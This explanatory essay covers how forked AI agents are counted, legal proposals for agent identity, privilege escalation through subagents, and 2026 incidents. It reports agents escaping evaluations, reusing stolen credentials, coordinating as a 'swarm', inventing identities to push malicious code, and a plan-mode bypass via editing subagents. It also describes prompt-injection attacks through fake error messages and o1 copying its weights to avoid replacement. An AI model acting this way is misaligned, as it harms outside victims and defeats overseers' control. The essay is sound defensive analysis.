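A ledger can list the purchasing agent as the holder of a duty, but if that agent then forks, two agents match the name. The harness can fix this by labelling each copy, but labels alone don't determine whether the copies count as one agent or two for other purposes, such as whether both may bid when a supplier allows one bid per agent, or whether the manufacturer's ban on an agent after a costly mistake also covers its copy.

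Whether a copy counts as the same agent as its parent determines what it receives. If they count as one agent, they share a single quota, and one order satisfies a duty to buy. If they count as two, they get two quotas and may have to place two orders.

### Five ways to count a fork

Suppose the purchasing agent forks at noon, and both copies start with the same goal of buying reliable parts at a good price. In the afternoon, Dana tells the parent to put reliability first, and her colleague Luis tells the fork to get the lowest price. By evening, the parent favours Supplier A and the fork favours Supplier B.

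| What counts as one agent | Number at noon | Number by evening | Main problem |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Model weights | 1 | 1 | Includes other companies' agents on the same model |
| Running instance | 2 | 2 | Separates copies that still act as one |
| Spawn tree | 1 | 1 | Hides the disagreement |
| Shared goals | 1 | 2 | Nobody can observe the moment of the split |
| Responsible owner | 1 | 1 | Includes the owner's unrelated agents |

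Counting agents by their weights is the easiest method to reject, because it would make buyer and seller one agent if Supplier B's sales agent ran on the same model as the manufacturer's agent. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews what philosophers have proposed as the unit of a mind in a language model. It reports that David Chalmers rejects the model itself as that unit, partly because the model behaves so differently in different contexts.

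Counting hardware doesn't tell us how many agents there are either, because a provider may process successive steps of one conversation on machines in different states, and one chip can handle many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin favour counting the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing happens. They argue that the steps of a conversation form a single unit because the model carries forward much more information from earlier steps than the transcript contains.

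This clearly counts two after the fork, but it doesn't identify which is the original. A fork can reuse its parent's cached processing, so both copies have the same connection to the morning's conversation, and only the harness's label makes one of them the parent.

Asking the agents whether they are one or many wouldn't help, because training can change their answers. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on statements about what "I" refers to, using 1,200 short dialogues for each version. Before training, the models judged an identical deployment to be themselves in fewer than 1% of responses. After training, the figure was 70% in models trained to identify with their weights, 80% in those trained to identify with their goal, and 0% in those trained to identify with one running process. A supplier that relied on such answers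 would let whoever trained the model decide how many bids it could make.

Beckmann and Butlin also cite a suggestion by Jones and colleagues that the right way to count agents may vary with context. That seems correct for practical purposes. For example, the manufacturer can count instances when it investigates a mistake and owners when it pays a bill.

### Tracing an act to a person and to an agent

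*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection, and Claude starts 17 copies of itself and consults AI agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI reports that the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points without permission. Some of the helpers no longer exist, and nobody can identify the agent that authorised the connection.

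The paper distinguishes "thin" from "thick" identification. Thin identification connects each act of an AI to a human principal, so that courts can hold a person responsible. Thick identification picks out the AI agents themselves as lasting units with coherent goals, so that penalties can change how they behave.

Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identification isn't enough, because owners can't foresee or monitor everything their agents do. They compare this to a shop employee who commits a murder that the employer may have had no way to prevent, so the law also needs to punish the employee. They think AI agents will respond to penalties too, because an agent that pursues a goal will avoid actions that make the goal harder to reach. Their argument doesn't require the agent to be conscious.

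Penalties work only if they reach the right agent. Suppose Anna and Betty are twins, and the law blames Anna for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will accept the punishment while Betty carries on. The law then has to punish both, as if they were one agent.

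Arbel and colleagues therefore count as one agent each coherent set of beliefs and desires that work together to produce actions. By this test, the purchasing agent and its fork are one agent at noon and two by evening.

Copying makes the principle hard to apply. A copy may include only the weights, or also the instructions or the whole conversation, and two copies may each keep a different part of the original's psychology. Even copies with identical goals can conflict. An agent that wants users to be helped can cooperate with its copy, but an agent that wants to be the one who helps them has a reason to compete with it. Both kinds of agent could have identical instructions, so the instructions may not show which goal an agent has. Researchers also can't yet reliably read an agent's goals from its weights, and its behaviour can mislead them.

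### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues avoid this difficulty by creating a legal unit, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", and letting agents sort themselves into A-corps. Humans own an A-corp and AI agents run it. It can hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.

An AI manager holds the A-corp's master key and can issue limited tokens to subagents. A bank would check each token against a public registry and refuse any act outside the token's limits. If the token is valid, the act counts as the A-corp's own, and the A-corp can't excuse itself by blaming a subagent. The registry also links the A-corp to its human owners, which provides thin identification.

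Thick identification is supposed to follow from the manager's interest in protecting the A-corp's money. Suppose one copy of Claude has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the master key, it might let the other copy only research cars to the airport. If it shared full control, the two could race to spend the money on different flights. A-corps that share control badly will run out of money, so the survivors should mostly be those whose agents pursue compatible goals, and no court would have to inspect those goals.

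The weakness of this mechanism is that it relies on badly run A-corps going bankrupt, and they may harm people before they do. Arbel and colleagues would by default limit the owners' liability to the amount they had invested. Courts could still reach the owners' other assets in some cases, such as fraud or inadequate capital.

Owners could also split risky work among many small A-corps. Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees and capital requirements to discourage this, and they note that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But some businesses do divide their risks this way. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, the plaintiff alleged that a taxi owner had spread his cabs among ten companies with two cabs each. The court held that this alone did not make him personally liable. So A-corps would need minimum capital in proportion to the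 harm they could cause.

Losing an A-corp also might not matter to the agents inside it. In Hao and Ho's tests, models trained to identify with their weights approved of being shut down and replaced by an identical deployment in 74% of responses, but by an unrelated one in only 18%. Such an agent is like the twins who don't mind which of them suffers. Closing its A-corp might not deter it if its copy worked for another. The models were responding to written scenarios, so their answers are weak evidence of how an agent would act with real money.

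The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wants to ban algorithms from running businesses, because he thinks such businesses would be used mainly for crime. A related worry is that an AI with harmful goals could behave well until its A-corp was rich. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can see and confiscate property that an A-corp holds openly, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping one that threatened the legal order. This reply is convincing only while courts can still enforce their judgments against the richest A-corps.

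The manufacturer's short-lived subagents probably don't need thick identification, because the manufacturer already owns the money, can restrict each subagent and is liable for what it does. An A-corp would be more useful for an agent that runs a business for years with little supervision.

### A public record for every copy

Blycha and colleagues want to register the agents themselves. They call an agent together with all the agents acting under authority derived from it a "collection", so the purchasing agent and its replicants form one. A company must register a subsidiary it creates, and the subsidiary then has its own legal identity and directors. But an agent can create a replicant without anyone registering it or recording the legal authority under which it acts, and the person responsible may not know the replicant exists.

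Their proposed system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would handle the creation of the buyer as follows:

1. The purchasing agent asks to create the buyer. Software called a legal interlock checks the request against the manufacturer's policy, which can limit the number of replicants, the layers of delegation, and the models and computers they may use.
2. If the policy allows it, the registry creates an entry for the buyer under the purchasing agent's entry, linked to the manufacturer.
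3. The buyer receives its own written mandate and a credential no broader than its parent's.
4. Before each significant act, the buyer's own interlock compares the act with the mandate. It can allow the act, refuse it or send it to a person.

A master mandate sets overall limits for the whole collection of agents and caps how often they can collectively ask a person for a decision. Without that cap, 40 agents could send 40 times as many requests as one. An agent is not allowed to answer a request from a replicant it created.

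The system works only if agents create replicants through software that the interlock controls. Someone who runs a copy of an open-weight model on private hardware can avoid registration. Banks and other participants could refuse to deal with that copy, so the system's benefit depends on how many of them join. Blycha and colleagues had begun testing the system in simulations by November 2026 but had no results yet.

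Under the A-corp proposal, by contrast, only the A-corp is registered, and its subagents carry tokens. That seems more practical for a spawn tree that disappears within an hour. A public entry for each of 40 agents would add little, because the manufacturer is liable for all of them and investigators could use its signed internal records to identify which one acted. Separate public entries make more sense for replicants that keep working for months and deal directly with outsiders.

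### If one promiser becomes two

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a human version of the fork. Surgeons divide his brain and transplant each half into a different body, and two people wake up with his memories, character and intentions. If only one half had survived, the person who woke up with it would have been Parfit. But two people can't both be identical to him, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. Parfit concludes that psychological continuity matters in survival, rather than identity, and that one person can have it with two later people.

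Suppose he had promised a friend $100 before the operation. The best answer is that the two people owe $100 between them, and the friend can collect it from either, but only once. Courts already treat some co-debtors this way, which is called joint and several liability. The division then leaves the friend no better or worse off. If neither person owed the money, a debtor could escape any debt by dividing, and if each owed $100 separately, the friend would get $200 for a promise of $100.

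The same reasoning applies to a duty to buy 500 parts, but not to a promise of secrecy, which both people must keep.

In *Survival and Identity* (1976), David Lewis argues that there were two people all along, who shared a single life until the division. Before the division, though, he counts them as one, just as a pedestrian who crosses where two roads have merged crosses only one road. The friend therefore heard one promise and can rely on only one, even though two people were making it.

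Parfit also suggests that a commitment may weaken as a person becomes less psychologically connected to the earlier self who made it. On that view, the fork that favours Supplier B by evening might be less bound to A than it was at noon. This would be a poor rule for business, because A would lose part of its claim through a change it couldn't observe. Commercial contracts often avoid a similar problem by stating that they also bind a party's successors.

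Most of the puzzle disappears for the manufacturer, which made the promise to A and hasn't divided. An A-corp would also remain a single debtor, however many copies worked for it. The puzzle would return if the law ever treated an agent itself as the debtor, because the agent could divide after making a promise.

### Limits that copies can evade

Many limits work only if creating another participant is difficult. If a data service gives each agent 1,000 free price lookups, the tree of 40 agents gets 40,000. An agent on the losing side of a 3–2 vote could make two copies of itself and win 4–3.

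Lotteries show the effect clearly. Suppose a supplier has one batch of scarce parts and draws the winner from ten customers' agents, so each has a 10% chance. If one customer enters k copies and the other nine enter once each, that customer's chance is

k / (k + 9).

With 40 copies, it is 40/49, or about 82%.

Copies can also cause trouble even when no one intends to cheat. A company that requires three independent quotes might receive all three from forks of one supplier's agent. If several forks vote on whether a supplier is reliable, they may all repeat a mistake from the conversation they share, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

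Computer scientists call the deliberate version a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur argued that such attacks are practically always possible without a trusted authority to certify identities. The overall ceilings that Blycha and colleagues propose protect the manufacturer from its own agents, but the manufacturer sets them because it runs the agents, so the ceilings don't by themselves stop it from attacking the supplier's lottery this way.

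Whoever sets a limit should therefore choose what to count:

| Limit | What to count | Reason |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Free lookups | Owners | Extra copies cost almost nothing |
| One bid per tender | Owners, including companies they control | Copies can pose as competitors |
| Votes on a factual question | Separate bodies of evidence | Forks may repeat the same mistake |
| Ban after an agent reads a malicious message | Every copy with that message in its context | Each may act on it |

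Counting owners can be too strict, because two factories in one company may have separate budgets and good reasons to bid separately. Often it's better to avoid counting. The data service could charge a small fee for each lookup, and the supplier could divide the scarce parts according to each customer's past purchases. Starting more agents would then bring no advantage.

### Agent identifiers

Several proposals would give agents identifiers that outsiders can check. Blycha and colleagues describe Kevin Werbach's three-tier registration scheme. The basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier. The standard tier adds facts such as the agent's function and the company responsible for it. The full tier also requires a surety bond, which sets money aside for claims, and a procedure for disputes. The European Union already requires providers to register certain high-risk AI systems, but its database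 lists systems and their providers without monitoring what the systems do.

An identifier alone shows that an agent took part in an event, but not who is responsible for it. A fork also needs its own identifier, but if that identifier isn't linked to the parent's, the fork looks like a new agent, and a parent with a bad record could escape that record by copying itself.

A better record would separately identify the owner, the spawn tree and the individual instance. A supplier could then apply a quota to the owner and still find out which instance had placed a faulty order. The harness would have to assign these identifiers and, as with other credentials, hold the keys that prove them.

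Even this record can't reveal that two owners are secretly working together, or that an agent is posing as a human customer. It also raises a privacy question. Arbel and colleagues compare their scheme to a credit card, where the shop checks that the card is valid but only the bank connects it to a person. A registry could similarly tell a lottery organiser whether two agents have the same owner, without naming the owner.

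Some agents will have no identifier. A service that wants to admit them anyway could make them all share one quota, so that starting more copies would not increase the total. Honest users without an identifier would have to compete with everyone else's copies for that quota, which would give them a reason to register.

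## How spawning can widen authority: faults, attacks and self-replication

A supplier that can identify an agent still can't tell whether the agent has more power than its owner intended. Security engineers call it privilege escalation when an agent gains the use of rights that nobody granted. Starting or directing other agents can cause this in three ways. The harness may create a child with default rights and leave out the parent's restrictions. Hostile text may mislead one agent, whose report then misleads the others. And an AI system may copy itself to a machine where somebody has stored keys, which the copy can use without anyone delegating them.

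### A read-only parent with a child that could edit

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has a plan mode in which the main agent may read a project and propose changes but may not edit files. Until May 2026, an agent in this mode could start a general-purpose subagent that could edit them. In one session, the model reasoned that it couldn't edit files itself but could launch subagents to do it, and then did so. The user had first found the gap by accident and was encouraging the model in this session to test it.

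The fault came from where OpenCode stored the ban on editing. OpenCode had one list of permissions for the session and another for each type of agent, and a new child inherited rules only from the session's list. The ban was in the plan agent's list, according to OpenCode's test for the repair, and the session's list was empty. The child therefore started with the permissions of its own type, which included editing.

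OpenCode fixed the fault in version 1.14.46 and described it in the release notes as a "security bypass". Nobody had attacked the system. The rule R(child) ⊆ R(parent) would have prevented the fault, and the harness could have applied it because it held both lists and could have compared them before the child started.

A harness can also fail to enforce a restriction placed on the child. In January 2026, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported in *Subagent readonly flag doesn't work* that a subagent marked as read-only would edit code when asked. Rules about what passes from parent to child don't help if the harness doesn't enforce the resulting limits.

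### Why OpenCode's repair was hard to keep

Passing on every restriction causes a different problem. OpenCode's tests include a controller agent that may not read files or run commands, but may start an executor that does both. A manufacturer might want the same arrangement for a purchasing agent that only hands out work. If the executor inherited all the controller's bans, it couldn't read files or run commands either. The repaired code therefore passed on every ban in the session's list, but only editing bans from the parent's own list.

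The two lists correspond roughly to the working grant each agent receives and the outer limit Dana sets for the whole task. The ban on running commands is specific to the controller's job, so it belongs in the controller's working grant. Plan mode is a promise to the user that covers the whole session, so it belongs in the outer limit. If OpenCode had stored plan mode in the session's list, even the original code would have passed it on.

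The repair also didn't give children all the permissions they needed. Kurki (2026), in *fix(opencode): inherit MCP tool allow permissions in subagent sessions*, reported that subagents could see the tools of connected tool servers but got an error when they tried to use them. The harness copied the parent session's bans but not its permissions for these tools. Kurki's proposed patch would copy those permissions, along with any rule that allowed the parent everything.

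That last addition could reopen the gap. The patch puts the copied permissions after the bans, and *Permissions*, OpenCode's documentation for version 2, says that the last matching rule takes effect. If the patched code works the same way, a copied "allow everything" rule would override the ban on editing. Kurki's tests check the broad permission and the ban separately, but not together.

OpenCode later let subagents use "their own configured permissions again", according to its *Changelog*, and OpenCode's *Agents* confirms that in version 2 a child doesn't get a restricted copy of its parent's permissions. The default rules for version 2 stop the plan agent from editing project files but let it start the general-purpose subagent, which may edit them. According to the documentation, then, a read-only parent can again have a child that edits files.

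A user can close this gap by allowing the plan agent to start only the explorer, a subagent that OpenCode describes as read-only. Both agents can still run shell commands under the default rules, so neither is strictly read-only. In July, OpenCode also changed its defaults so that subagents can't start their own subagents. That leaves fewer handoffs where a rule can be lost, but it doesn't affect subagents that the plan agent starts directly.

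In LangChain's software for building agents, a child inherits its parent's rules if the developer gives it no list of permissions, but has no restrictions if the developer gives it an empty list. Someone who deletes the last ban from a child's list but leaves the empty list in place could therefore accidentally free the child from all its parent's bans.

The best default is to enforce the session's bans on every agent, so that a child's own list can grant only rights the session allows. The controller could then still start a more capable executor, but no agent could start a child that edits files during a planning session. An operator who wants an exception should have to specify it.

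### How a child's report can capture its parent

An attacker can widen an agent's authority even if the permission rules work as intended. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested teams of agents that had to open hostile files and web pages. The tests used three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) and five methods of deciding which agent acts next. The teams ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but Crew AI worked only with the two OpenAI models.

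In a typical attack, the hostile content imitated a technical message, such as an error, and suggested a fix. The agent that opened the content included the message in its report. The orchestrator, which assigns work to the other agents, relied on the report and told another agent to carry out the fix. Doing so ran the attacker's program, which would have given the attacker control of the user's computer. In effect, the reading agent became a confused deputy, because it presented the attacker's request as its own finding.

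Triedman and colleagues ran the main web attack 60 times on each pairing of a model with an orchestrator. They used three versions of the false message and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. They compared this attack with two simpler ones: instructions planted in the content by previously known methods, and a direct request from the user to run such a program.

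| Framework and method | Web attack, GPT-4o | Web attack, reported average | Planted instructions | Direct request |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 64% | Not reported | 1% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 45% | 0% | 50% |

The 58–90% figure thus applies to one model and one kind of attack. Triedman and colleagues report lower averages across all the models, 45–64%, although simple averages of their model-by-model figures come to about 49–77%. On either measure, the attack often worked where the simpler ones failed.

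The models' tendency to refuse harmful requests gave little protection against the web attack. When a user directly asked GPT-4o to run the malicious program, it refused 72% of the time and never completed the request. In the web attack, the orchestrator received what looked like a progress report from another agent, so it had less reason to refuse.

Even when one agent recognised the danger, the others didn't always benefit. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the program. As with a secrecy rule, a refusal helps the rest of the tree only if the harness or the refusing agent passes it on.

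The success rate depended heavily on how the attack arrived. When one web page contained both the false message and the program, the attack succeeded against the three AutoGen set-ups only 19–22% of the time. MetaGPT ran the program in 3% of tests when the attack came from a local file and 45% when it came from the web. The four models are also from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current product would fail. The experiment is better evidence of how an attack can spread through a team.

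Two other reports from 2025 describe related attacks. Rehberger's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* showed that a hijacked coding agent could change the settings of another coding agent on the same computer, so that the second agent ran with permissions its user had never approved. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described "agent session smuggling", in which a malicious remote agent slips extra instructions into an ongoing A2A conversation. In Unit 42's demonstration, a financial assistant bought shares without its user's consent.

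### Why narrower children don't stop a hijack

None of the agents in Triedman and colleagues' main attack needed more rights than its parent. The reading agent couldn't run programs, and the agent that ran them was meant to. The attack would have succeeded even if the rule R(child) ⊆ R(parent) had held at every step, because the reading agent passed the false report up to an agent with more power.

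The agent at the top of the tree should not have had the right to call an agent that runs programs. A user who asks to see a file doesn't need any agent to run it, so the harness could have left the program-running agent out of that session. Muruaga's list of forbidden combinations could also block any attempt to run a program after an agent has read untrusted content. But programmers often want agents to download software and run it, so this rule would also stop a lot of legitimate work.

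Suppose the price researcher finds a claim on a web page that a supplier will show its prices only after a test order. The researcher reports this, and the purchasing agent tells the buyer to place the order. The buyer's grant covers only the existing order with Supplier A, so this attempt fails. But the purchasing agent still has its own right to spend $10,000 and may place the order itself. It would be safer if the agent that reads the researcher's reports had no right to spend anything. The manufacturer could arrange this by having a trusted issuer give the spending right directly to the buyer.

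Asking a second model to check whether each step suits the user's goal is a weaker defence. In *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2025) found attacks that got past such checks even when advanced models did the checking. A well-made false error message makes the harmful step look like a sensible way to finish the job. The researchers propose deciding which agent may call which, and in what order, and having software enforce that plan. This should work well for routine purchasing, but less well for an agent that has to change its plan when it meets a real error.

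Newer models also accept direction from other agents too readily, even when no attacker is involved. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI's August 2026 summary of an incident with its own models, concludes that agents didn't consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. One agent paused because it recognised that its instructions didn't cover an attack on another company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Neither agent was the other's parent, so the first should have treated the message only as information.

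### A copy that inherits from its machine

When an agent starts a child through its harness, somebody decides what the child gets, if only by accepting a default. Self-replication skips that decision because the copy is an ordinary program, and the operating system gives it the rights of the account it runs under. If that account can read a file containing the password for a supplier's website, so can the copy. If the copy logs in, the website receives a valid password and has no delegation chain to check.

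Cloud computers often supply temporary credentials to the programs that run on them, so a copy may not need to find a stored password. In July 2026, during the incident with OpenAI's models, agents collected such credentials by running a small script on another company's servers. The script contained no AI model, but a copy of an agent running there could have obtained the same credentials.

If a copy runs without the parent's harness, it is no longer bound by limits that depend on that harness, such as the cap on the number of children, the script that checks emails and the ledger inside the manufacturer's own software. Limits enforced at the resource still apply. If the payment provider allows $10,000 in total, it will refuse anything above that, whether the request comes from the buyer, a fork or an unauthorised copy on a rented computer. The manufacturer should therefore put its most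 important limits where money or data leaves its control, and avoid storing powerful keys on machines that run agents.

### Tests in which somebody asked for a copy

Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published their tests, called RepliBench, in 2025. The tests contain 86 tasks in 20 groups and cover the four parts of self-replication described earlier. Breaking the process into parts let the researchers measure progress without creating a copy that could spread on the internet.

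Black and colleagues tested five models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 when given the hardest version of each group's tasks. The models could rent computers from cloud companies and take weights from weakly protected storage, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. Black and colleagues concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

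Ten attempts make success look easier than it is. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of single attempts, independently of one another, its chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

which reaches 50% when p is only about 6.7%. A model that can try unobserved may well get ten chances. One that sets off an alarm at its first failure may get only one, and it must succeed at all four parts to keep a copy running.

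In an earlier study, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), Pan and colleagues at Fudan University made the stronger claim that two open-weight models could replicate themselves. Agents running on Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and those on Qwen2.5 72B in 9 of 10. The test was easier because the agents already had their weights on the local computer and didn't have to steal them or pay for another machine. The study now matters mainly as an early demonstration that a model could do the technical work of starting a second copy.

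In both studies, the researchers told the models to replicate or to carry out steps towards it, so the results measure ability, not inclination. In tests by Apollo Research in 2024, OpenAI's o1 model sometimes found memos stating that its developers would replace it. In 2% of those cases, it tried to copy what appeared to be its own weights, though nobody had told it to. The weights weren't real, and the scenario gave the model a goal, a threat to that goal and an easy way to act.

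These models are all far behind current ones, so their failures don't show what today's models would find difficult. Zhou and Freeman's warning that small models may soon spread by themselves is a forecast, not an observed case. The incidents of July 2026 are better evidence of what recent agents do with access nobody gave them, although those tests weren't designed to measure replication.

### The UK incident of July 2026

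On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system the institute was using to test AI agents' hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had run one exercise 122 times, with seven models on two simulated networks. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

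The most important finding about authority is that agents picked up access from one another. One agent posted public notes on the code-sharing site GitHub explaining how to reuse accounts it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI's account of the same tests adds that Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. Sol got this token even though neither agent had started the other.

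AISI hadn't specifically told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Better rules for passing on prohibitions wouldn't have helped, since nobody had written one against this. In some runs, a mistake in the task also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope, but AISI points out that some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

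These results show that an agent may use a credential it finds for its task without asking whether anyone has authorised it to do so. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the agents had a difficult hacking task, open internet access and fewer safeguards than commercial products. AISI also can't yet tell when the agents understood that their targets were real.

### OpenAI's agents and the shared login

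The incident at OpenAI was larger. In July 2026, agents in a hacking evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

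The agents were supposed to work separately, but OpenAI had given many of them the same login to Artifactory, an internal service for downloading software packages. In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes there. The login already allowed this, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw. Over the following weeks they used the notes to exchange files, credentials and methods of reaching the internet. OpenAI removed the shared login from new work in early July, but agents soon found another way to leave messages.

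On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, checked that they worked and posted them for the other agents. Agents then used some of these to get further into Hugging Face's systems, where they collected more powerful credentials. Some agents began to work for the group instead of on their own tasks, and described themselves as a "swarm". The agents passed on goals as well as access, and no parent agent decided which of them should receive either.

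Most of the agents involved were stuck. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the answer they needed to submit, but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the intrusion didn't improve their scores.

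The agents obtained their credentials in several ways, and a different control applies to each:

| Credential | How agents obtained it | What could have limited its use |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Shared Artifactory login | OpenAI gave it to many workloads | A separate login for each run, with the right to download only |
| Artifactory administrator rights | Agents used the shared login to exploit a flaw | Repairing the flaw; a narrower login might have blocked the first step |
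| Hugging Face users' credentials | An agent found them in public and posted them | Credentials that work only for a sender with a particular private key |
| Hugging Face's internal credentials | Agents took them from servers they controlled | Giving each server fewer rights |
| Artifactory signing key | Earlier agents left it in readable storage | Replacing the key |

OpenAI chose to pass on only the credential in the first row to its agents. Attenuation, the rule that a parent may grant only a subset of its rights, would have helped most there, because an agent that could only download packages couldn't have left notes for the others the way the first ones did. The agents got the other credentials by routes that no harness controlled, and attenuation has no effect when an agent reads a password on a public website.

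Tying the 14 posted credentials to private keys would have made them much less useful, since copying the text would not have been enough to use them. The same measure wouldn't fully protect the credentials on Hugging Face's servers, because an agent that controls a server can use its private key while there, even if it can't take the key off the server. For the same reason, a hijacked buyer could misuse its own payment right without stealing anything.

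On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found the stolen signing key among files that earlier agents had left behind, and used it to create new administrator credentials for themselves. Nobody had granted them access. They could have used the key even if the agents that stole it were no longer running, so shutting down every copy is not enough to end such access.

### Did any of the agents copy themselves?

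AISI's incident report mentions no agent copying itself and says that none tried to break out of the test environment. OpenAI's account of the intrusion describes agents copying credentials, private data and code, but not model weights or a running agent. When several agents worked on one attack, OpenAI's evaluations had already started each of them.

OpenAI's agents did take several of the other steps towards replication. They took over other companies' computing resources, created a lasting user account and gained administrator rights over clusters of computers. Reid and colleagues list agent populations that replicate or capture shared infrastructure among the failures that can arise when agents interact. OpenAI's agents captured infrastructure but did not replicate. OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to take their own weights, so it is unclear whether they could have done so.

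OpenAI has since moved the research model's weights into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. Most companies can apply the same restriction to a whole spawn tree without hindering legitimate work, because an agent that buys parts or writes software never needs to read its own model's weights. Agents that do AI research are an exception, since training a model requires access to its weights. If the manufacturer's agents run on an open-weight model, restricting access achieves little, because a copy could download the weights from the internet.

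## Ending a grant: revocation, orphaned agents and unfinished work

An agent can keep access it should have lost, even if it stole nothing. Suppose Dana stops the purchasing agent while its negotiator is waiting for Supplier B to reply. If nothing stops the negotiator too, it may go on bargaining for parts that the manufacturer no longer wants.

Reid and colleagues call subagents orphaned instances when they go on running "invisibly and ungoverned" after somebody terminates their supervisor agent. They trace the problem to gaps in how organisations manage their agents' identities and life cycles. Their main remedy is recursive shutdown, in which an agent that shuts down signals its subagents to do the same. In case that fails, they recommend a time limit on each agent's life and ceilings on the number of subagents and the resources they use.

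The fallback matters because a parent that crashes sends no signal. Dana may also be stopping the parent because it ignores instructions, in which case it may ignore the instruction to stop its children too. The harness should therefore keep its own list of each agent's children and stop them itself.

Stopping every child immediately isn't always best, though. Reasonable defaults depend on why the parent ended:

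| What happened to the parent | What its children should do |
| :- | :- |
| It finished | Finish first, or report to another agent |
| It crashed | Pause before any irreversible step until somebody takes over |
| The user stopped it | Stop, and hand back unfinished duties |
| It lost the user's trust | Lose their sensitive rights at once, until somebody has checked the instructions it gave them |

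### Four ways to end a grant

The simplest method is to give each credential a short life and stop renewing it. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest a formula for how much an agent can still do after somebody withdraws its authority:

exposure = v × (T + δ),

where v is the number of operations the agent performs per minute, T is the token's lifetime in minutes, and δ is how long news of the withdrawal takes to arrive. This is the worst case, in which the issuer renews the token just before it hears the news. If the withdrawal comes at a random moment, the average is roughly half as much.

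Suppose an agent makes six calls a minute and the news takes ten seconds. The last column below gives the number of tokens that a tree of 40 agents needs in an eight-hour day:

| Token lifetime | Calls after withdrawal, at most | Tokens issued per day |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 hour | 361 | 320 |
| 5 minutes | 31 | 3,840 |
| 1 minute | 7 | 19,200 |

Shorter lifetimes also make the agents more dependent on the issuer. With one-minute tokens, a two-minute outage at the issuer stops all 40 agents. The number of calls is a poor measure of harm, since a buyer can place a $10,000 order with one call. A five-minute token is reasonable for reading part numbers, but for orders and payments the server should check on every call that the grant is still valid.

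A lease is a grant that ends unless somebody renews it. If the purchasing agent has to renew the negotiator's three-minute lease every minute, the negotiator loses its access within three minutes of the purchasing agent crashing, even without a signal. The lease can also survive two missed renewals, so a brief network fault doesn't end the negotiator's work. In a deeper tree, a child's lease should never outlast its parent's. Otherwise the translator's lease could be renewed just before the negotiator's ran out, and each layer could add up to three more minutes of access.

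The manufacturer can end access faster with a revocable intermediary, a program that holds the real credential and forwards the child's requests. Switching off the intermediary blocks the next request, no matter how widely the child has shared the intermediary's address. This works even with a supplier's website that cannot revoke passwords. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, a system that keeps reusable credentials away from the agent in this way and cancels session tokens when the user withdraws the permission behind them. The drawbacks are that the work stops if the intermediary fails, and that each child needs its own intermediary, just as it needs its own key.

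Cascading revocation withdraws a grant and every grant that depends on it. If each grant records its parent, as the certificates in *InterSAGE* do, withdrawing the purchasing agent's grant also ends the negotiator's and the translator's. The withdrawal still has to reach the services that accept these grants. Reid and colleagues add that a withdrawal in the middle of a long task must interrupt the agents, so checking permissions only at the start isn't enough.

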